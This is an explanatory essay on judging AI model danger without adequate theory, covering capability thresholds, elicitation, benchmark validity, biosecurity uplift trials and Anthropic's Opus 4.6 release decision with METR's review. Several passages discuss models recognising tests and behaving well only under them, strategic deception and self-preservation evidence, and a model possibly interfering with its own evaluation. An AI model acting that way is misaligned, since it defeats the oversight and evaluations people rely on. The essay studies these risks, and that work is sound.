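# Expert judgement as a guide to AI danger before adequate theory exists

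## What does it mean to call an AI model dangerous without a theory of danger?

Companies that develop advanced AI models have to decide before each release whether the model is safe enough to offer to the public and with what protections, even when safety tests are inconclusive. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several companies that released new models with additional safeguards in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models would give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon. Google's safety summary for a newer model, Gemini 4 Argon, likewise could not rule out that the model had reached various capability levels that the company treats as hazardous, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

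Nobody has an accepted theory of which properties of an AI model, in which conditions, lead to severe harm, so people rely on expert judgement. An expert judgement is a conclusion that a knowledgeable person reaches by weighing evidence, without a rule or model that determines the answer. For example, a virologist might read a few hundred of a model's answers and conclude that they would save a beginner some time on background reading but would not enable them to complete the laboratory work. She may well be right, but she cannot derive her conclusion from a theory, and she has no agreed way to show that a colleague who weighs the same answers differently is mistaken.

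### The terms of a release decision

Decisions of this kind mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. An evaluation is a test meant to show what a model can do or tends to do. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes them as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds further protections. OpenAI uses named grades, and in November 2026 it determined that GPT-6.2 Astra met the "Critical" grade for cybersecurity, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

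A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists them among the company's new processes. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, which is the set of conditions under which the argument holds. In its sketch of a safety case for a frontier model, the objective is to keep the probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model lacks the ability to cause such an event because it falls short of a set of capability "red lines". The evidence for where those lines belong includes expert consultation. The case for meeting the numerical objective therefore rests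 partly on expert judgement, but the sketch, which is offered only as an illustration, doesn't show how to convert that judgement into a probability.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states its main claims in words rather than numbers. For example, it calls unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment (a tendency to act against human intentions) "very unlikely" in the models it covers. Words are arguably more candid than numbers here, given how little anyone can currently calculate.

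### Danger as a disposition

Dangerousness here means a model's disposition to cause or enable severe harm in given circumstances. A disposition is a property that concerns what would happen under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions ever arise. The standard example is fragility. A wine glass is fragile even if it sits untouched in a cupboard for fifty years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) distinguishes the stimulus that triggers a disposition from the manifestation that follows. For a poison, the stimulus is being swallowed and the manifestation is death.

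Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, apply this idea to AI. They treat both capabilities (what a model can do) and propensities (what it tends to do) as dispositions, but argue that capabilities vary with the demands of the task and propensities with incentives. For example, a model's accuracy at arithmetic falls as the sums get longer, while it may become more likely to give out hazardous instructions when the user claims a good cause or when nobody seems to be watching. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". This definition depends heavily on what counts as trying, because a model that fails a test may lack the ability or may not have tried, and its score is the same either way.

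How dangerous a model is depends on its setting as well as its capabilities and propensities. If a model can write working code for breaking into a hospital's network, whether harm follows depends on whether the model tends to refuse, whether the person asking knows how to get round the refusal, and what the model can reach when it runs, which might be a chat window or a live internet connection and a set of passwords. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues for assessing the configured system in its operating conditions, since developers may never have tested a safeguard with the permissions and components they use in deployment. The setting also includes the rest of the world. If the hospital repairs its software, the model becomes less dangerous to it, even though the model itself has not changed.

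A model's dangerousness depends partly on its surroundings and on people's values, which makes it a less tidy property than fragility. The philosopher David Lewis held that all dispositions are intrinsic, so that two exact duplicates must share them. But two copies of one model can differ in dangerousness if one sits behind filters and anyone can download and modify the other. *An ontological analysis of risk in Basic Formal Ontology* (2025) discusses a view on which a risk is a disposition whose realisation is undesirable for certain agents. On this view, the disposition exists whatever anybody wants, but whether it counts as a risk depends on who would mind its realisation. Hardly anyone disputes that mass death is undesirable, but people have to choose how much lesser harm should count as severe, and even a complete science of AI behaviour would not settle that choice.

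Why not simply say that a thing is fragile if it would break when struck? Philosophers have found several counterexamples to that definition, and each has a rough counterpart in AI:

- A glass wrapped in packing material would survive a blow, yet many would still call it fragile. The packing masks the disposition, much as a content filter masks what the underlying model would do.
- A device could make a live electrical wire go dead whenever something is about to touch it. The wire is live, but every attempt to check finds it dead. A model that recognises a test and behaves well for as long as the test lasts poses a similar problem, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often.
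- A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but the sound it makes when struck might so enrage a bystander that he tears it apart. Testers who coax a harmful act out of a model with a sufficiently contrived story face the same doubt: they may have found a standing tendency, or they may have manufactured the result.

Good behaviour under test therefore does not disprove dangerousness, and bad behaviour does not quite prove it.

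### How one would measure it

Voudouris and colleagues set out three steps for measuring a disposition. The evaluator first proposes which features of the situation causally affect the behaviour. The next task is to find a way of measuring those features that does not depend on how the model performs. Then the evaluator holds the model fixed, varies the features systematically and records how the probability of the behaviour changes. In symbols, the aim is to estimate

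p(v | π, θ)

where v is the behaviour, π stands for the relevant features of the situation and θ for the model's own hidden properties. Before any of this, the evaluator has to decide what the subject is: the bare model, the model with its filters, or the whole product. A fragile glass stays fragile inside a protective box, and it would be a mistake to report the strength of the box as the strength of the glass.

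In arithmetic, for example, one might suppose that sums get harder for a model as they involve more steps, more digits and more carrying. One grades the problems on those features before the model sees them, then tests the model across the whole range. The result is a curve or surface that shows, for example, the largest number of steps at which the model still nearly always succeeds. The grading must be independent of the model's results, because if "hard" only means "whatever models get wrong", the curve explains nothing. For a propensity such as giving out forbidden advice, the features to vary would be how strongly the user justifies the request, how urgent or vulnerable the user seems, and whether there are signs of monitoring.

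Nobody can ethically have a model help release a pathogen to see what happens, and a model might have the ability without ever showing it in a permissible test. Voudouris and colleagues suggest testing models on harmless tasks that share their structure with dangerous ones and extrapolating from the results, as engineers estimate a material's tensile strength from its behaviour under safe loads. The comparison seems to understate the difficulty of testing AI. Materials laboratories routinely pull sample bars until they snap, so engineers can check their extrapolations against real failures. Evaluators can copy a model as often as they like, but they cannot ethically let a copy cause serious harm to check theirs. Somebody also has to identify the features that harmless and dangerous tasks share, which Voudouris and colleagues call the primary scientific challenge.

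### What a mature theory would supply

Engineers have the kind of theory for metal fatigue in aircraft that is missing for AI danger. They know that fatigue failures happen because repeated loading makes small cracks grow, and they know which conditions matter, including the size of the loads, the number of cycles and corrosion. They also have curves that relate the stress on an alloy to the number of cycles it survives. From these they can estimate the life of a wing that has never flown. Because the theory is imperfect, they still test full-size structures and add safety margins, but they use the theory to choose the tests and size the margins.

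AI researchers know rather little about what causes models to behave as they do. According to *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026), practically all useful safety assessments are behavioural, because researchers do not yet understand the insides of models well enough to evaluate safety rigorously from them. Researchers can still establish that some feature of a situation changes a model's behaviour without knowing the mechanism, just as people knew that harder blows break more glasses long before they knew about molecular bonds.

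The lack of theory is probably most harmful when evaluators have to choose which conditions to vary. Everyone knows to vary the force when testing for fragility, but Voudouris and colleagues concede that researchers do not yet know which characteristics of a cybersecurity task make it hard for a model, or which cues most strongly elicit deception. An evaluator who varies the wrong conditions can collect a lot of data and learn almost nothing about the disposition being tested.

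There are plenty of numbers about AI models, but few of them measure danger. Methods have improved. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) presents a mathematical model of propensities that contains a standard model of capabilities as a special case, and its predictions of performance improved when they included propensities as well as capabilities. But this work is still far from a scale for sabotage. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) points out that the first version covered only four propensities: a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of offering opinions on matters outside one's knowledge.

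That leaves predictions about untested systems. Bengio and colleagues write that developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train a new model, and that computer scientists cannot offer the robust, quantified assurances that mature safety-critical industries often require. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) holds that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability even in a model that already exists.

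### Theory-laden and weakly justified

Being theory-laden and being weakly justified are separate properties of a judgement about AI danger. A judgement is theory-laden when its content or interpretation depends on background assumptions. It is weakly justified when some reasons support it, but too few or too uncertain ones for it to count as established. Calling such judgements suspect because they rely on theoretical assumptions, or because they have no theory behind them, confuses the two properties.

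Voudouris and colleagues use the contrast between touch and the thermometer to describe the change they want to see in AI evaluation. Someone who touches an iron railing on a winter morning may judge it colder than the wooden bench beside it. This judgement takes no explicit theory, but it is false if both have stood outside all night, because metal feels colder only by drawing heat from the hand faster. The reading on a calibrated thermometer does depend on theory, since it assumes that the liquid expands regularly with heat and that the maker fixed the scale correctly. It is still about as well justified as everyday claims get, because people have tested those assumptions for centuries.

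A judgement about AI can therefore rest on an assumption and still be sound, if the assumption is well supported. A judgement that seems to make no assumptions needs the same scrutiny. For example, part of Anthropic's case against hidden misalignment is that experience with its earlier models suggests the problem is unlikely in the newer ones. This assumes that the new models resemble the old ones in the respects that matter, and nobody can yet list those respects. Anthropic's own list of limitations includes the possibility that relevant capabilities and propensities change suddenly with scale, in which case the assumption could be false.

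Such hidden assumptions also help explain why new test results so rarely end an argument. *The limits of black box evaluations* points out that people who disagree about theory are liable to disagree about what the results mean for safety. In thermometry such a disagreement would be short-lived because the parties could test the assumption, but in AI the assumptions often go unstated, and there may be no agreed test for those that are stated.

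For now, many judgements that a model is or is not dangerous will be both theory-laden and weakly justified, and only the weak justification is a defect. Justification comes in degrees, and the virologist's reading of those few hundred answers is better justified than a guess, though less so than a fatigue calculation. This leaves three questions. May a developer or a government act on such weakly justified judgements, given that waiting is also a decision? How should people revise them as evidence and theory improve? And for which kinds of system do they fail, so that an expert's confidence is no longer a reason to believe them?

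## Why can test results not replace expert judgement?

In early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions about troubleshooting laboratory problems in the experts' own specialities, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models. That score alone does not show that the model was dangerous, just as a score near zero would not have shown that it was safe. Either conclusion requires assuming that the test drew out the model's full ability, that the questions represent the real task, that the ability carries over to a real user, and that the evaluators have not missed another route to harm. The score cannot confirm any of these assumptions, so experts have to judge them.

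### From a score to a verdict

Evaluators have to use prompts, tools and repeated attempts to bring out a model's abilities, a process called elicitation. A low score may only mean that they did not try hard enough, so a verdict of "safe" assumes that their elicitation succeeded. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes tests in which models came close to one danger threshold with little elicitation. With more effort, the evaluators might have found that the models had already passed it.

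The questions also have to represent the real task. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that a low score is reassuring only if a model must be able to do the test task to do the dangerous one. A high score is alarming only if a model that can do the test task can probably do the dangerous one too, and there are several reasons to doubt this. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that models may have seen similar questions in training, and that some tests can be solved using simple statistics such as the length of a genetic sequence. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduced a test of 100 routine laboratory tasks in November 2026, acknowledges that older tests built around images from scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday work.

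In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial to test whether the ability carries over to real users. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave half the internet alone and half the internet plus leading AI models with safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The group with models did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of statistical significance) and tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

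Results were very different on written and computer-based biology problems. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. Both studies used models from around mid-2025, so the difference probably comes more from the tasks than from the models. An evaluator who had seen only the second study would have had good reason to expect the first to turn out differently.

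Even a perfect study of novices would miss other routes to harm. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes how AI agents can run some biological design tools themselves and let experts try far more designs than before. A test of how well a model answers a beginner's questions would not detect either change. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators might eventually list the routes open to human attackers, but they see no way to justify such a list for an AI acting on its own, which might notice routes that people do not.

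Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) names incomplete coverage and construct validity among the limits of its biology tests, but concludes that releasing the model openly is unlikely to add to the risk of catastrophe. That conclusion may well be right, but someone had to judge that the gaps did not matter, because the test results could not show this. Bengio and colleagues note that companies and governments rely partly on such tests for highly consequential release decisions, even though their validity is often hard to assess.

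### One result, two readings

Two deliberately unrealistic thought experiments show how much people's interpretation of a test result depends on what they already believe about the model. In both, evaluators see only the model's inputs and outputs.

A model that gives expert answers to every question on a bioweapons test may have a real command of the biology, or it may be a look-up table that contains only those questions and good answers to them. The test results would be identical, but the table could not help anyone with a question that wasn't on the test.

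A model that fails every question may lack the knowledge, or it may recognise the test questions and route them to a harmless component that answers poorly, while using its full ability on everything else. The evaluators would see the same results in either case.

People with different theories of how models work will read the same result in opposite ways. Someone who thinks models mostly memorise will discount a high score that alarms someone who thinks they generalise, and a low score that reassures one person won't reassure a colleague who suspects concealment. Nobody believes today's models are just look-up tables of memorised answers, but people believe this because of what they know about how developers build models and how earlier models behaved, which is the kind of background theory at issue. Concealment is the more troubling possibility, because evaluators can expose a look-up table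 by writing fresh questions and keeping them private, but this wouldn't work on a model that can tell any test from real use.

The laboratory trial set off a dispute of this kind. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that some people took the result to confirm the importance of tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes only from hands-on practice, while others took it to show that the models of mid-2025 were not yet good enough. If the first group is right, novices should remain fairly harmless as models improve, but they may not if the second group is right.

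Rodriguez and colleagues went back to the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks for one task, assembling pieces of DNA. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces. Only 12 people in that group succeeded, which suggested that manual skill was the obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people made their last attempt with the right pieces and the right method, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could be as high as 12 in 29, or 41%. The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

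This favours the second reading but doesn't settle it, because nobody knows how the others would have done with the right materials. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, arguing that the simplest path to misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills. The two analyses are not fully independent, since they share an author and come largely from one organisation, SecureBio.

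### How far scores move with the evaluator's assumptions

The choice of theory affects the score itself as well as its interpretation. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that nearly every AI benchmark (a standard set of test questions) silently adopts a theory from human testing known as classical test theory:

φ = θ + ε

Here φ is the observed score, θ the true ability and ε a random error that averages out to zero. Anyone who reports a model's average accuracy as its ability is assuming something like this. For people it is a fair approximation, because a tired student's slips are more or less random. AI models also make systematic errors, which depend on how a question is phrased, on the model's settings and on what came earlier in the conversation. Jo and Wilson therefore add terms for these effects:

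φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

Here s(xᵢ) is the shift due to the wording of question i, r(h) is the shift due to settings, and g(c) is the shift due to context. Most benchmarks word each question in only one way, so an evaluator cannot separate θᵢ from s(xᵢ) and has to assume that the wording makes no difference on average.

Jo and Wilson tested that assumption on seven small open models and eight tasks, such as picking out rhymes, spotting sarcasm and recommending films. They used 20 rewordings of each question and compared each model's accuracy on the original wording with its average across the rewordings. The two differed by up to 15 percentage points in either direction, depending on the model and the task. Accuracy varied more on individual questions, where accuracy on a single rewording was typically 10 to 50 points away from the average for that question. On questions about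 causation, two smaller models beat larger models from the same families under the original wording but lost to them under the rewordings.

They then estimated ability under four theories. Besides averaging, they used:

- Item response theory, which gives more credit for success on harder questions. One model had the same accuracy on two tasks but received a lower ability score on the task with the easier questions.
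- A cognitive diagnostic model, which estimates separate skills from the questions that require them. Under the skill map that Jo and Wilson chose, poor film recommendations could only count against a model's social reasoning.
- A Bayesian network of skills, which also allowed for world knowledge. Some of the same errors could now count against world knowledge instead, and the estimates of social reasoning rose markedly.

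The last contrast seems the most relevant to danger. If a model fails a test of laboratory planning, the score alone does not show whether it lacks the necessary knowledge of biology or only misreads diagrams. The difference matters a great deal because a user could easily make up for the model's trouble with diagrams.

Scores are not arbitrary, since averaging and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order. In a smaller check on GPT-4.1 and its mini version, the score gaps between original and reworded questions were generally smaller, at roughly 0 to 8 points for film recommendations and somewhat more for graduate-level science. But developers compare scores with fixed thresholds, so a difference of a few points can change the verdict when a score is near a threshold.

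### Construct validity and the missing network

Construct validity, a concern in psychology for decades, is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts of how to establish it. On Denny Borsboom's causal account, the property must exist and differences in it must cause the differences in scores. This is hard to show for an AI model because researchers have so far traced mainly narrow behaviours to internal mechanisms. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane ask instead whether the evidence supports the inferences people draw from a score. Freiesleben objects that this gives little help in working out what the property is.

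Freiesleben prefers Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's 1955 account, which holds that a property gets its meaning from its place in a nomological network, a web of testable relations to other properties and to observable behaviour. Human reasoning has such a network. In the leading theory of cognitive abilities, reasoning covers narrow tasks such as continuing a number sequence, and it should correlate in particular ways with other abilities such as working memory. If scores on a new reasoning test showed none of those correlations, psychologists would suspect the test. Freiesleben therefore wants researchers to draw up the network before they write the benchmark. He accepts that a network for AI models may differ from the human one, but he sees a practical advantage in studying models, because researchers can easily give one model a great many tests.

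A developer who claims only that a model answers 80% of a given set of questions needs little more than good sampling. The claim that a model is dangerous is far broader. A network to support it would have to connect test scores with refusals, what users manage to do, what safeguards stop and, ultimately, harm.

Researchers have tested few of the connections between test results and real danger, and the early results are discouraging. Hong and colleagues found that strong benchmark performance did not lead to significantly more novices completing the laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a test called SPIKE-Bench, in which a model's refusals were a poor guide to how risky its protein sequences were. There are no data on the link to actual catastrophe. Relations that hold in one setting may also fail in another, and models change faster than anyone can study them.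 METR counted four launches of new frontier models while the trial was running.

Kalaitzidis (2026) argues in *The Evaluation Trap* that once researchers build models to do well on a benchmark, the field gradually redefines the ability being tested as whatever the benchmark detects. If so, agreement between several tests might show only that their designers shared an assumption. This risk seems greater for loosely defined abilities such as "reasoning" than for growing a cell line, where the cells either survive or die.

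### Lower and upper bounds

In late 2024, Barnett and Thiergart argued in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can set lower bounds on a model's abilities but not upper bounds. A model that breaks into a computer system can do at least that much, but one that fails might still succeed with better tools or further training, and there is no principled way to tell when testers have drawn out everything a model can do.

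Their main example is a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws known as buffer overflows. Another team then gave the same model better scaffolding, the surrounding software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. With it, the model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts. Treating the first result as the model's limit would have underestimated its ability by a factor of twenty.

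Later work suggests that the lower bound is less firm than it sounds. A correct answer shows that the model can produce that answer, but if the model memorised it in training, it may lack the wider ability. Jo and Wilson's rewordings raise a similar doubt about whether a model that succeeds on one phrasing will succeed on another. Barnett and Thiergart themselves acknowledge that an ability shown in one context may not transfer to others, so the bound strictly applies only to the tasks in the test.

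Later evidence mostly supports them on upper bounds. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices working with the same models, so the novices left much of the models' ability unused. METR makes a similar point about the laboratory trial, in which 40% of participants with models never uploaded an image for troubleshooting help. Companies used to treat scores below expert level as a sign that a model was not yet dangerous. Now that models beat experts on most biology benchmarks, METR considers benchmarks alone insufficient for assessing the risk.

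Still, the trial did produce a rough upper bound. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. An effect larger than 2.62 is therefore improbable, at least for similar novices using mid-2025 models over eight weeks. The bound applies only to what people achieved with the models, and the models may be capable of more. For misuse, what people achieved may be the more useful measure, since evaluators only have to do better than the likely attackers. It helps little with an AI system acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human drew out. The bound also goes out of date quickly, because newer models no longer make some of the mistakes that held participants back.

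### The evidence on loss of control

Loss of control is the danger that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what an AI system does. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to it, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. Three of the reviewers rated each study on construct validity, content validity (whether the test covers the whole property) and external validity (whether the findings hold outside the experiment), and settled disagreements by majority vote. Some studies bear on several properties, so there were 25 assessments in all.

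No study achieved high external validity. Only one assessment received the top rating for content validity, and its result was evidence against situational awareness (a model's ability to use knowledge of itself and its circumstances). Six of the eight properties were rated "weakly plausible". Autonomous replication was rated "speculative" because the two studies of it had opposite results, and situational awareness was rated "weakly implausible". These labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence, so "weakly plausible" does not mean "unlikely".

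Many of the weaknesses came from artificial scenarios. In most of the deception studies, for example, the experimenters had prompted or strongly guided the model towards deceiving, so they may have produced the result themselves.

Uuk and colleagues also estimated how the verdicts would change with a different rater. Under stricter ratings, all six "weakly plausible" properties except strategic deception would fall to "speculative". More generous ratings would raise agency and strategic deception to "highly plausible". Situational awareness ranges from "highly implausible" to "weakly plausible", so the choice of rater can reverse the verdict. Explicit rules for grading evidence made these disagreements visible, but people still had to decide which flaws were serious.

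The review is itself limited because it favoured influential studies, which probably over-represent striking positive findings. The raters also had access to AI-generated lists of possible flaws, so their ratings were not wholly independent. The studies cover models only up to mid-2025, and the verdict on situational awareness in particular may be out of date, given the reports that models now distinguish tests from real use more often.

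It seems that better studies could only partly close the gap. Uuk and colleagues suggest that researchers who follow responsible practices may be unable to achieve high external validity for the most dangerous properties.

### How tests constrain judgement

Tests are still needed, because their results can count heavily against a judgement even when they cannot replace it. The laboratory trial surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had predicted its outcome, and METR reports that several of them somewhat lowered their estimates of current risk. The trial also established how well novices do without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had surveyed 77 people beforehand, including biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong track records. Because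 these predictions were on record, it was harder for anyone to claim afterwards that they had expected the result.

Tests constrain judgement more tightly when evaluators state their assumptions. Jo and Wilson propose an "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators would record what a higher score means, how the tasks relate to underlying skills, which sources of variation they held fixed, and whether the conclusion holds under another plausible theory. They consider the objection that benchmarks are only rough engineering aids and do not need such a card. This objection seems fair when a team uses a benchmark to improve its own model, but much less so when a company cites the score as evidence of safety.

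Barnett and Thiergart would go further and make disclosure a legal duty. In *Declare and Justify*, they propose that developers publish and justify each assumption behind their evaluations, and that outside experts review them. The DNA-assembly task shows how such review can help. The original analysis assumed that people who had requested the right materials went on to use them. Other researchers were able to show that this was often false because the notebooks and transcripts survived.

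Disclosing an assumption does not make it true. Barnett and Thiergart believe that developers cannot currently justify several of the most important assumptions, especially for AI systems that act on their own, and they want regulators to halt development when the justification is inadequate. Others might accept a weaker justification for a model whose release the developer can reverse. The two sides would disagree about how much risk to accept on uncertain evidence, and further tests of the model could not settle that disagreement.

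## How do developers and evaluators use expert judgement today?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early February 2026, after deciding that the model could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic had built tests for this, but the model did so well on them that they no longer helped. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. It published the results and later let METR review them, so outsiders know more about this decision than about most other such decisions.

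### The decision on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic worries that AI that can do AI research might speed up progress so much that the company's ways of assessing and reducing risk would no longer work. Its policy at the time set a threshold, called AI R&D-4, at the point where a model could do the whole job of a junior researcher who works remotely. A model that could do most of a junior researcher's short tasks, but not the whole job, would not qualify.

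Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 describes how specialist teams tested several versions of the model and wrote a report on its capabilities. A separate internal team criticised the report, and Anthropic consulted outside experts on the results. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who oversees Anthropic's scaling policy, made the final decision.

Weaker models' poor scores on simple research tasks had been enough to rule out that they had reached the threshold, but Opus 4.6 scored too well for that. In one test, the model has to make a piece of code run faster, and Anthropic treats a 300-fold speed-up as equal to 40 hours of work by a human expert. Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold with an experimental scaffold, more than twice its result with the standard one. But speeding up code is far from doing a researcher's job, which involves weeks of ambiguous work with other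 people, and Anthropic had no test of that kind of work.

Anthropic surveyed 16 technical staff. The main question was whether three months of improvements to scaffolding and tools would, with more than 50% probability, make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Several of those five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, for example that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five. It reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, and it gave the final result as 0 out of 16.

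Anthropic had not set a pass mark in advance. It broadly expected a model past the threshold to get many affirmative answers across most areas of work, but it is hard to say whether five out of 16 would have counted as "many".

The staff also gave reasons. Some thought the model had enough "raw power" for the job and had seen it finish a week's work in under a day with some help. But they found that it lacked taste, struggled to revise its plans when it learned something new, and lost track of large codebases. These comments seem more informative than the count because they identify weaknesses to look for in the next model.

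The choice of respondents also affected the results. Earlier surveys focused on the heaviest users, whose work may be unusually easy to automate. This time Anthropic included people from general research channels and infrastructure roles, though it acknowledged that someone who rarely uses a model may not have an informed opinion of it. Respondents estimated that Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%. Anthropic described these estimates as more modest than those from the earlier surveys.

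### Experts in the biology assessment

Anthropic drew on more outside expertise to judge whether Opus 4.6 could help someone make a biological weapon. In one trial, people with PhD-level expertise wrote protocols for reconstructing a difficult virus, and Anthropic counted the critical failures in each protocol, out of a possible 18. It had previously treated an average below 4.5 failures as an important warning sign. After analysing the threshold further and consulting experts, it lowered this figure to 1.8, which it thought better reflected the obstacles people meet when they physically carry out a complex protocol.

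Participants using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, so changing the warning threshold made no difference. It could easily matter for a later model, since an average of three failures would have set off the old warning but not the new one. The case for the new threshold rests largely on what experts believe about laboratory work.

Other biology tests were no longer reassuring. Opus 4.6 was the first Anthropic model to pass the rule-out level on all six short computational biology tasks. More than a dozen specialists also probed the model. They generally found that it made research faster and broader, but that it did not consistently produce original ideas and was prone to overconfidence and invented citations. Anthropic concluded that the model remained below its next biological threshold, but said it was still substantially uncertain, partly because restrictions on access to information limited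 its understanding of who the attackers might be and what they would need.

### METR's review

Later in February Anthropic published a Risk Report, which used the staff survey to support a much broader claim. This was that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which came out in May, agreed with that conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it. METR made several criticisms of the survey:

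- Only 16 people responded. METR rated this a minor issue that made the survey a weaker source of information.
- The wording may have encouraged reassuring answers. The title named the safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule in or out, and the key question stood in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR rated this as minor too.
- The lowest probability that anyone could choose was "under 50%". METR considered this a significant issue, because the answers were compatible with any probability between 0% and 50%.
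- Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied a higher risk. Employees might feel more pressure to sound reassuring in a conversation than in a survey. METR had no reason to think that the pressure was strong in this case, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges.
- One of those five people never directly answered the question. Anthropic said that this person was clearly answering something different, and counted the missing answer as a "no". METR called this a significant issue in its original review. It removed the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.
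- METR doubted that respondents were calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they gave would match how often such things happen. Its own trial had found that experienced programmers took 19% longer with early-2025 AI tools while believing that the tools made them faster, according to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025).

The answer options seem to be the most serious problem. Suppose all 15 respondents had privately put the chance at 30%. Each would have ticked the lowest box, and Anthropic could have truthfully reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold, even though a 30% chance is not very low.

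A larger sample, even of a thousand, would have given a more precise estimate of how many staff would say yes, but it would have revealed little about whether "no" meant a 2% chance or a 45% chance. If the 16 had been a random sample of technical staff and all of them had said no, one could be 95% confident that fewer than about 17% of the whole staff would say yes, since 0.83^16 is about 0.05.

The survey was probably better suited to its original purpose, which was to decide whether a model had crossed a yes-or-no threshold. For that decision, it is reasonable to ask whether people think a crossing is more likely than not. The same answers were weaker support for Anthropic's claim of very low risk, because that claim requires much finer distinctions among low probabilities.

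METR also found that Anthropic's argument had gaps no survey of this kind could close. Anthropic assumed that models would automate AI research before research in other dangerous fields, so it treated AI research as an early proxy for the others. METR thought this assumption was likely true but wanted an explicit argument for it. Ruling out full automation also does not rule out a dramatic acceleration. If AI systems ran every experiment and analysed every result while people only chose the overall direction, progress might still become dangerously fast.

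METR agreed that the risk was very low because of its own tests of the model, and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it substantially automating a dangerous field of science. Anthropic had also privately shared evidence, such as examples of the model's mistakes, which METR found useful but not sufficient. With only the original Risk Report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

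METR's agreement therefore doesn't vindicate the survey. By May, months of public use had provided good evidence about Opus 4.6, but Anthropic could not have had that evidence when it released the model in February. Developers will lack such evidence whenever they release a model, unless they assume that the new model closely resembles the last one.

The review had limits. Anthropic could veto publication, although it did not and redacted nothing. METR also depended on what the company chose to tell it. After a previous review of Anthropic, METR acknowledged that it had to trust that many of the company's answers were in good faith, and that its methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the process.

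### Anthropic's own account of the limits

Anthropic had conceded much of this at the time of release. Its system card called the case for ruling out the threshold more tenuous than for any previous model and said the company was in a "gray zone". Anthropic thought it highly likely that near-future models could cross the threshold. It also disclosed that staff, under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it. A misaligned model could in principle have interfered with its own assessment, though Anthropic did not believe this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6.

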